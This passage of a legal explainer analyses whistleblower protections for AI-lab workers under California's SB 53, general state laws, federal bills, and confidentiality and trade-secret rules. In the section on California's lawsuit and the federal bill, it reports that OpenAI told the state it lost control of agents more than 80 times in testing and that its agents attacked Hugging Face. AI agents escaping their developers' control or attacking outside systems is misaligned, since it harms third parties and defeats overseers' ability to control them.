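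Employees can also ask for a temporary injunction, which could be the most valuable remedy in SB 53. A court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from asserting their rights. An order that kept a researcher in her job during the case could also keep her shares vesting, although the company could still dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

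The act lets a court award legal fees to a successful plaintiff but does not list back pay or other damages, and it sets no deadline for suing. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that these gaps will lead to long and expensive litigation. That seems likely, but the act preserves remedies under other California laws, so an employee's lawyer would normally add claims under those laws to the same lawsuit.

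### Why the legislature narrowed the bill

An earlier draft covered employees, contractors, corporate officers and board members, according to San Francisco Public Press. Its article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the bill left an Assembly committee on 29 August 2025 with one weakening amendment and had undergone dozens more changes by 5 September. A spokesman for the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener later said he could not recall many of the details.

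Besides removing contractors, the late amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that had caused harm, dropped independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that existing law already covered AI whistleblowers and set a clear standard by requiring a violation of law. They considered "specific and substantial danger" too subjective for a field in which researchers often disagree about what is risky.

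They have a point about uncertainty, but they made an important error about existing law when they wrote that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave San Francisco Public Press a different reason for the narrowing. If too many people had protection, he said, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, which were worried about their trade secrets. This is a better argument for limiting who can receive reports than for limiting which workers are protected. A contractor who writes confidentially to the attorney general reveals little to competitors, and the act already exempts such reports from public records requests.

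Other early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the newspaper that the narrower definition threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened an expert group after vetoing an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, and that group had also recommended broader coverage. Anthropic supported SB 53, including its whistleblower provisions.

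### California's general whistleblower law

Employees whom SB 53 leaves out can still use section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers almost every employer in California. The section protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), she can disclose it to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also testify before a public body holding an inquiry. A separate California law on employees' political activity applies more to protest than to disclosure.

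SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not "covered". A product manager with no safety duties can therefore report that her company broke its published framework, because that violates a state statute. Section 1102.5 does not protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no law, however serious the danger is.

Section 1102.5 uses the same contributing-factor standard. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022, unrelated to the Lawson case against Fidelity), the California Supreme Court confirmed that an employee does not have to prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext. Wallen Lawson said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so the shop could not return it. He reported this, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. An employer that retaliates also faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000, according to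 Shouse Law, a California law firm.

Section 1102.5, the general law, does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates trade secret confidentiality. A developer might use this exception against an engineer who gives the state detailed information about how a model works, even if she reasonably believes that the company has broken the law. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, so a covered employee who reports under it should be in a stronger position.

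### Dismissal against public policy

California's courts have also created a claim for employees whose dismissal violates a fundamental public policy. It began with *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which an employee said the oil company had dismissed him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The policy must benefit the public and appear in a constitution, a statute or certain regulations.

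*Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) is the closest precedent for AI safety. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and complained to his managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court allowed his claim because federal aircraft safety regulations expressed a public policy that his dismissal might have violated. An AI lab employee could compare a model that failed its safety tests to Green's defective parts, but she would need a law that served the same purpose as those regulations.

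SB 53 might be that law. An engineer without safety duties could argue that it expresses a public policy against concealing catastrophic risks and that firing her undermines that policy. The company would answer that the legislature deliberately left employees like her out of the protected class. Her argument seems stronger if she reported false safety statements, which SB 53 forbids, than if she reported only a dangerous model. If she wins, she can recover lost pay, damages for emotional distress and sometimes punitive damages. Unlike the statutes, this claim has no fixed list of whom she can report to, but that is a weak basis for going to the press.

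### Does California's lawsuit against OpenAI help employees?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not all confirmed cyberattacks.

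Bonta's two claims are public nuisance and violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He may have turned to these older, broader laws because SB 53 imposes no general duty to test models safely. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

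The lawsuit probably makes it easier for an employee to argue that she reported a violation of law. Section 1102.5 requires that she had reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and she can now point out that the state's chief law officer holds a similar belief. Her argument would be strongest if she reported the kind of conduct Bonta alleges, such as poorly isolated tests or misleading safety statements.

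The word "unfair" could matter even more, because a practice can be unfair under the competition law even if no other law forbids it. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If the courts accept this, testing a model dangerously could violate a state statute, and any employee in California could report it under section 1102.5, even if they didn't expect it to cause 50 casualties.

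However, a complaint is only one side's argument, and a court may reject this theory. The complaint would also be less useful to employees who reported before November 2026, because a court would look at what they could reasonably have believed when they reported. The lawsuit offers little help to someone who warns that the next generation of models will be too capable to control, because that is a prediction about the technology and Bonta's case concerns what OpenAI has already done.

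### New York and Illinois

The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois treat danger as a separate ground for protection, with no minimum number of deaths.

| Law | Workers | Subjects | Recipients | Notice to employer first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some covered colleagues | No |
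| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees generally | Violations of law | Public agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors and public bodies | Usually, before telling a public body |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees, including some contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Public agencies, supervisors, officers, board members | No |

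New York's section 740 used to protect employees only if they reported an actual violation of law that endangered the public. Since January 2022, they have needed only a reasonable belief that there is a violation or a danger. New York therefore protected reports about safety practices that might not be illegal, in every industry, before California passed SB 53. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect such reports.

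Before going to a public body, an employee in New York must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the problem, or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The law also makes exceptions for physical harm and danger to children. An AI researcher who expects a catastrophe in three years might struggle to call it imminent, so she would be wise to tell her supervisor in writing before contacting a regulator.

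It is uncertain how New York's courts would apply the danger test to AI. Under the old law, the state's highest court held in *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990) that fraudulent billing was not a danger to public health or safety. A warning that a model could help someone make a pathogen is much closer to the subject of the statute, but a court could still find it too speculative to be "specific".

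New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2025, the California committee's analysis listed whistleblower protections as part of the bill, but San Francisco Public Press reports that the enacted law leaves them to section 740. Because a breach of the RAISE Act is a violation of law, an employee who reports one would not also need to prove danger.

Illinois amended its Whistleblower Act, effective January 2025, to add the danger test and protect internal reports. An employee needs only a good-faith belief, which appears to be an easier standard to meet than New York's reasonable belief. The Whistleblower Act covers reports of any violation of state law, so employees don't have to rely on whistleblower terms in SB 315, the AI law Illinois has since enacted.

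The amended Illinois act may protect some disclosures to outside evaluators. It covers disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer about the disclosure. An employee in Illinois who told a manager at METR about a hidden danger could therefore be protected if her company had a contract with METR and the manager told the company about her warning. The provision would be of limited use in the AI industry at present, since most of the leading developers' safety researchers work in other states.

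## What would the AI whistleblower bills before Congress change?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give workers in every state a federal right to report serious dangers from AI, even when nobody has broken a law. They could report to a public authority, a member of Congress or their own managers. The bill would not protect them if they went to the press, the public or, in most cases, an outside evaluator such as METR.

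Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, according to the Senate's official record, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, the same day, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, traces the proposal partly to the controversy over restrictive agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

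### What employees could report

The text of the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

An AI security vulnerability is any security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, meaning a system at or beyond the state of the art at the time, by theft or other means. An engineer who finds that outsiders can copy the weights of her company's newest model could report it. If the flaw exposed only a long-outdated model, she would need another ground for her report. The definition covers people who acquire a model, not a model that escapes on its own, so a warning about an attack like the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face would probably have to qualify as an AI violation.

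An AI violation includes any breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. Few federal laws mention AI, but many general ones apply to it. For example, a company that misleads customers about its safety tests may breach the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business practices.

The bill covers reports of violations of federal law, but not of state law. To be protected, an employee who tells Congress that her company ignored the safety framework it published under California's SB 53 would have to identify a federal law that the company also broke, or rely on the bill's provision on danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend extending the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, because states are legislating faster than Congress.

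The provision on danger defines an AI violation as a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths. But the employee must reasonably believe that there is a danger and that someone has failed to respond to it appropriately. Gitau and colleagues found no precedent for this condition in federal whistleblower law, and they warn that a company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence.

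The condition could cause the most trouble for employees who report early. If a researcher discovers that a model can help design a pathogen and writes to the Attorney General the next day, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. It could make the same argument if she told only her manager. The wording might therefore lead employees to report internally and wait before they contact the government. New York requires something similar but makes an exception for imminent danger.

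A court could soften this condition by treating the decision to keep running a dangerous model as a failure to respond. The employee would also need only a reasonable belief, not proof, that the response was inadequate. Even so, deleting the condition would be simpler. In their August article, Sayidali and two colleagues describe the bill as protecting disclosures of danger and don't mention the condition, although all three had signed the July analysis that criticises it.

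The bill's definition of AI is broad, but it excludes a "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as a word processor. A company might argue that this exclusion applies to a chatbot inside its office software. An employee could reply that another part of the definition covers machine-learning techniques in general, without that exclusion.

### Who could report, and to whom

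The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. A recruiter who learned of a concealed danger would have the same protection as a safety researcher. The bill would apply to anyone in commerce who pays the worker, including a bank or hospital that uses AI.

A worker would be allowed to report to the Attorney General, the "appropriate regulatory official", regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell a supervisor or anyone "working for the employer" who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or address the problem. She could also testify or assist in an official investigation.

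Sarbanes-Oxley has a very similar list, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Tides* that it does not cover the press. A court would probably read this list the same way. An employee who gave test results to METR on her own initiative would also be unprotected, unless METR's staff counted as "working for the employer", which is hard to reconcile with their independence.

The bill may also protect reports to state agencies, because it drops the word "Federal" from Sarbanes-Oxley's reference to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state regulators and attorneys general by name, which would be safer for employees than relying on an omission.

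The bill would only partly protect evaluators' staff. It would bar METR from firing an employee for reporting a lab's violation to the Attorney General, but it would not stop the lab from ending her access to its models, because the lab doesn't employ her. The threat of losing access could matter more to an evaluator, whose work depends on it.

### How a worker would bring a claim

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

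The department would handle her complaint under section 42121(b) of title 49, the procedure Congress wrote for airline workers. She would get the contributing-factor standard, but probably only 90 days to complain, because that is the procedure's deadline and the bill does not set another. Gitau and colleagues list much longer limits of six years from the retaliation or three years from when she learned the relevant facts, with a maximum of ten years. Those limits apply to the later lawsuit, which she can bring only if she has complained to the department, so a worker who relied on them could lose her claim within months.

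Critics of the bill tend to overlook an advantage of the aviation procedure, which lets the department order an employer to reinstate a worker before a full hearing if it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated. An appeal does not suspend the order. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add court injunctions for the same purpose, which would still be useful because judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce the department's preliminary orders under Sarbanes-Oxley.

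A worker who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation including legal costs, and any other appropriate remedy. The bill does not offer whistleblowers financial awards, as the SEC does, or fine employers. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue per violation, because they think a fine has to scale with revenue to matter in an industry where companies often take in more than $5 billion a year.

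### What the bill borrows from older laws

Congress has often written whistleblower laws for one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* groups the bill with earlier laws of this kind, including the Energy Reorganization Act, which has covered nuclear workers since 1978, and AIR21, the aviation law of 2000. Much of the bill's wording comes from these and other statutes.

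| Feature of the bill | Older law with similar terms |
|---|---|
| "Substantial and specific danger" | Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Complaint procedure and burdens of proof | AIR21 |
| List of recipients, and the right to sue after 180 days | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Double back pay and long deadlines for suing | Dodd-Frank Act |

The nuclear and aviation laws work alongside regulators with detailed safety rules. A mechanic who sees an airline skip a required inspection can point to the rule it broke. An AI researcher usually has no such rule to cite, so she would depend much more on the danger provision and on how courts interpret its untested condition about the company's response.

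The nuclear law also protects a worker who refuses to take part in a practice it prohibits, if she has told her employer that the practice is illegal. The AI bill does not protect refusals. An engineer would be protected for reporting an illegal release, but the company could still fire her for refusing to carry it out.

AIR21 originally covered airlines and some of their contractors but not aircraft manufacturers in general. Congress extended it to manufacturers in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. That delay is a good reason to decide now whether the AI bill should cover people who test models but aren't employed by a developer.

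### Contracts, unpaid testers and shares

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but identify three gaps in it, beginning with confidentiality agreements. The bill would prevent contracts from waiving workers' rights and employers from forcing retaliation claims into arbitration. This addresses a concern in the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that companies can neutralise whistleblower laws through the agreements they require employees to sign.

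A company could still ask employees to sign an agreement that appears to forbid every outside report. An employee who didn't know the agreement was partly unenforceable might stay silent. Sayidali and colleagues want a rule like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes it a violation to impose such an agreement, whether or not it silences anyone. The SEC has obtained an $18 million penalty under that rule. Such a rule seems their most valuable proposal, because it would help people who never consult a lawyer.

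Gitau and colleagues are also concerned about unpaid testers. Under the bill, a developer that pays an independent researcher to attack its model would count as her employer, but an academic who does the same work unpaid would have no protection if the developer closed her account. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone given access to a company's non-public system under a written agreement. That would help invited testers, but not researchers who probe a public product on their own initiative. Developers need to be able to suspend misused accounts, so a court would have to distinguish genuine misuse from retaliation.

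The remaining gap is equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures of about $557,000 a year for the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If half of that pay is equity, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $557,000 excluding equity and $1.1 million including it. The difference could be far larger for someone with several years of unsold shares.

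The bill does not mention shares. A California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz* (2024) that stock options are not wages, although that ruling concerned state law. An employee would have other arguments under the bill, which forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" and allows any appropriate remedy. A company that cancelled a former employee's vested shares because she wrote to Congress would probably violate it. It is less certain how a court would value unvested shares in a private company, and there would be much less doubt if the bill explicitly covered equity.

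Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure if earlier reports had failed, if reporting through official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They would exclude classified information.

### The attempt to pass the bill in September 2026

A coalition of 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reports. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in November. It is unclear who objected or why.

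Republicans blocked two other AI bills at about the same time. Senator Rand Paul blocked one that would have required developers to install an emergency off switch (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He argued that such an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software. The other was a safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

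Paul's argument about breadth has less force against the whistleblower bill, which covers nearly every employer that uses AI but does not tell anyone how to design a product. A stronger objection is that the bill's danger test is vague, as trade groups said of similar wording in SB 53. Companies could also worry about trade secrets, since the bill protects reports to any member of Congress and sets no rules for how members handle what they receive.

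Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI sees little in the bill that would benefit the industry. In Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, he said the bill would mainly protect reports of danger and that at worst it does not go far enough.

### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment, SA 6115, to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so it can carry measures that would otherwise never get a vote. Grassley's bill, S. 1792, already covers independent contractors, though Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on it by adding contractors.

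To become law, the amendment has to be in the final text that both chambers approve. In early December, it was not clear whether it would be included.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act the same month. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues say the draft's whistleblower terms follow the same good practices as Grassley's bill "to an extent" but have the same three gaps.

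The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

The FRONTIER Act would make Grassley's bill more useful if Congress passed both. A developer that broke its federal safety duties would commit an AI violation, which an employee could report without having to show a danger or an inadequate response.

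### How federal pre-emption would affect state protections

Grassley's bill has no clause overriding (pre-empting) state law on the same subject, so employees could probably use both. The closest precedent is *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a laboratory technician, had reported radioactive contamination at a nuclear fuel plant. The Labor Department rejected her federal complaint because she filed it too late. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the federal nuclear whistleblower law did not prevent her from also suing under state law.

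The Great American AI Act draft would affect state law much more. Its first title would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers.

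New York's section 740, California's section 1102.5 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act would probably survive, because they apply to every industry and do not regulate how anyone builds a model. SB 53's ban on retaliation might also survive, because it is a rule about employment. Its requirement for an anonymous internal channel is more vulnerable, because a company could describe the channel as a form of incident reporting.

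Even if the ban on retaliation survived, it would protect fewer reports. SB 53 protects employees who report breaches of its transparency rules, but they would have no such breaches to report if federal law removed those rules. Section 1102.5 would still protect employees in California who reported a breach of any federal replacement. They would have the least protection if Congress overrode the state's safety duties and enacted neither replacements nor a federal whistleblower law.

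Supporters of Grassley's bill signed a coalition letter, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), urging Congress never to trade state authority over AI for federal whistleblower protection. According to a summary Trahan released in November, more protective state laws would stand. But a summary cannot override a statute's text, and 203 state lawmakers have warned that companies would use a pre-emption clause to challenge state measures in court.

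The federal government can also discourage state protections without pre-empting them. Utah's HB 286 would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. A state House committee approved it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

### The incoming Congress

Unless Congress passes S. 1792, H.R. 3460 and the FRONTIER Act before 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Control of the committees may make it easier to get a hearing, but Republicans could still delay a bill in the Senate and President Trump could veto it. House Democrats had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI.

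Several incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate technology companies, including AI developers. Grassley's bill would protect an employee who assisted such an investigation with information about an AI danger or violation. Until Congress passes it, a lab employee who volunteers information to a committee must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, the contractor statutes or state law, if any of them covers her.

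## What can confidentiality agreements and trade secret law forbid?

An AI developer can usually forbid its employees to give non-public information to journalists, the public or an outside evaluator. It generally cannot forbid them to report a suspected violation of law to the government in confidence, whatever they have signed. An employee who wants to warn about a danger that breaks no law has less protection, because several of the rules that override secrecy apply only to suspected violations.

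A company can sue a worker for breaking a contract or revealing a trade secret even after she has resigned.

### What each clause can do

Confidentiality clauses forbid workers to disclose certain information, such as unreleased test results or the design of a model. Non-disparagement clauses forbid current or former workers to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret. A former researcher who writes that her old employer is reckless probably hasn't disclosed confidential information, but she may have broken a non-disparagement clause.

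Equity-forfeiture clauses let the company cancel a worker's shares or options if the worker breaks a condition. Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator. The hearings are usually closed to the public, and courts can rarely overturn the result.

| Clause | What the company can usually enforce | What it cannot enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Secrecy about non-public research, products and plans | A ban on reports that a whistleblower law protects, or secrecy about public facts |
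| Non-disparagement | A promise not to criticise, often in return for severance pay | A ban on protected reports or, in California, on most disclosures of unlawful acts at work |
| Equity forfeiture | Loss of shares under conditions the worker accepted when she received them | Loss of shares as punishment for a protected report |
| Arbitration | A private hearing for most disputes | Arbitration of Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims, or a bar on investigations by public agencies |

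### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as writing that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes another passage from her article, which reports that employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning pay in shares that they had already earned by staying for an agreed period. Piper estimated that this equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

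Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI in April. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He refused to sign the exit agreement, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its research, because he still had to keep the confidentiality promises he had made as an employee.

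Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it (also quoted by Pixel Envy). Vox then obtained documents that complicated his account, including a letter, signed by another senior executive, that told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep her units. Altman himself had signed founding documents for the company that held the employees' equity, and these gave OpenAI broad power to cancel it. The documents show that this power went beyond a standard exit form, though Altman's signature does not prove that he had read those passages.

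Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his. According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI industry whistleblowers, OpenAI also released former staff from their non-disparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual. A senior employee who had negotiated for OpenAI not to criticise her may therefore still be barred from criticising the company.

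No court decided whether OpenAI could have carried out the threat. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and a former employee could have argued that OpenAI was offering her only what she already owned. OpenAI could have answered that her shares had carried the condition from the start. Former employees of a private company can often sell their shares only in sales that the company organises, so the company can also put pressure on a critic without cancelling any shares.

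### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about these and other agreements and described it in a letter to the agency dated 1 July 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that the agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took concerns to federal regulators. They also alleged that workers had to waive their right to whistleblower awards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before contacting regulators, but OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. In an August letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) wrote that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures.

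The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which bans obstructing communication with the agency. A company breaks the rule if it enforces, or threatens to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against someone who tells the SEC about a possible securities violation. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC obtained $130,000 from the engineering company KBR over a form that told witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss them without permission. The SEC did not know of anyone the form had silenced. OpenAI's statement that it never took back any equity would therefore not be a complete defence.

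The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy technology company, paid $225,000 to settle charges over separation agreements that allowed workers to contact the SEC but made them give up any whistleblower award. The OpenAI whistleblowers alleged similar terms, but AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on their complaint.

Rule 21F-17 would not help an employee whom OpenAI threatened for giving an interview, or for reporting a dangerous model to Congress if the report had no connection to investors. Employees also cannot sue under the rule.

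### Similar agreements at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. AIWI reports that the company removed them from its standard agreements in 2024 and said it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. That promise would give less protection to a former employee who criticised its management for other reasons.

Meta has enforced non-disparagement terms against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, who published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. Meta took her to arbitration over an agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency ruling forbade her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Her lawyer says he cannot promote the book either.

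Wynn-Williams nevertheless testified about Meta to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. A private agreement gives a company weak grounds for blocking testimony to Congress, but it can keep a former employee from repeating the same criticism at other public events, such as a book festival.

### Limits in California and federal labour law

Besides SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts for covered employees, California limits silencing agreements in general. Section 12964.5 of its Government Code, in force in its present form since 2022, bars separation agreements that stop a worker from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including any conduct she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. The rule exempts some settlements of claims that a worker has already filed.

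Section 12964.5 does not limit disclosures to listed recipients, so it may let a former employee describe unlawful conduct to a reporter without breaking a non-disparagement clause. But it is part of a statute about discrimination and harassment, and a court might not treat a breach of AI safety law as an unlawful act "in the workplace". It also expressly lets employers protect confidential information that does not involve such acts, so it would give little help to a researcher who wanted to reveal a danger that breaks no law.

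Employees can also argue that a confidentiality agreement violates federal labour law. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces private-sector workers' right to act together. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to 11 employees it was permanently laying off, on condition that they did not disparage it or reveal the agreement's terms. The Board held that offering such broad terms was illegal, whether or not the hospital enforced them, because they might discourage workers from using their labour rights.

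The ruling is now less secure. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the Board's new rule, and in February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that read the decision broadly. The withdrawal left the decision in place, since only the Board or a court can overturn it. Republicans gained a two-to-one majority on the Board in December 2025, but the Board traditionally overturns precedent only with three votes, so the ruling's survival may depend on later appointments.

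Even if applied in full, *McLaren Macomb* protects workers' interests as employees, and it generally does not cover supervisors. An engineer could use it to challenge a clause that stopped her discussing pay or staffing with former colleagues, but it would help her much less if she wanted to tell the public that a model was dangerous.

### Trade secrets and the whistleblower immunity

A company can sue over a trade secret even without a written confidentiality agreement. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Model weights and training code almost certainly qualify. The mere fact that a model failed a safety test is less likely to qualify, because keeping it secret may be valuable mainly for avoiding bad publicity. A court can forbid further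 disclosure and award damages, which it can triple if the worker acted wilfully and maliciously.

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code makes an exception for whistleblowers. It gives immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if the disclosure satisfies three conditions:

1. The worker gives the information to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer.
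2. She gives it in confidence.
3. Her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Suppose an engineer believes her company made false statements about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, and that part of its training code proves this. She can show the code to her own lawyer and ask whether the company has broken the law. She can then send it confidentially to the state attorney general. If she also used the code to bargain for larger severance, the company could argue that reporting was not her only purpose.

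A disclosure to a journalist fails the first condition, and usually the second as well, because the journalist intends to publish. The statute allows information to reach an official "directly or indirectly", but a newspaper article is hard to describe as an indirect disclosure in confidence. Sending a trade secret to METR without permission would also fail the first condition.

Warnings about lawful dangers do not meet the third condition. If no law forbids a model with unreadable reasoning, a researcher who tells a senator about one in confidence is not reporting a suspected violation. Some reports under SB 53 have the same problem. SB 53 can protect a covered employee's job when she reports a catastrophic danger, but it does not expressly give her immunity from a federal trade secret claim. A court might refuse to let a company sue over a report that state law protects, but the employee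 would be safer if she described the danger without revealing how the model works.

The immunity also covers court papers that a worker files under seal. A worker who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation can use trade secrets in that case if she keeps them sealed. Employers must give notice of the immunity in confidentiality agreements made since May 2016, directly or by referring to a policy that explains it. An employer that doesn't give notice cannot recover the extra damages or its legal fees from that worker.

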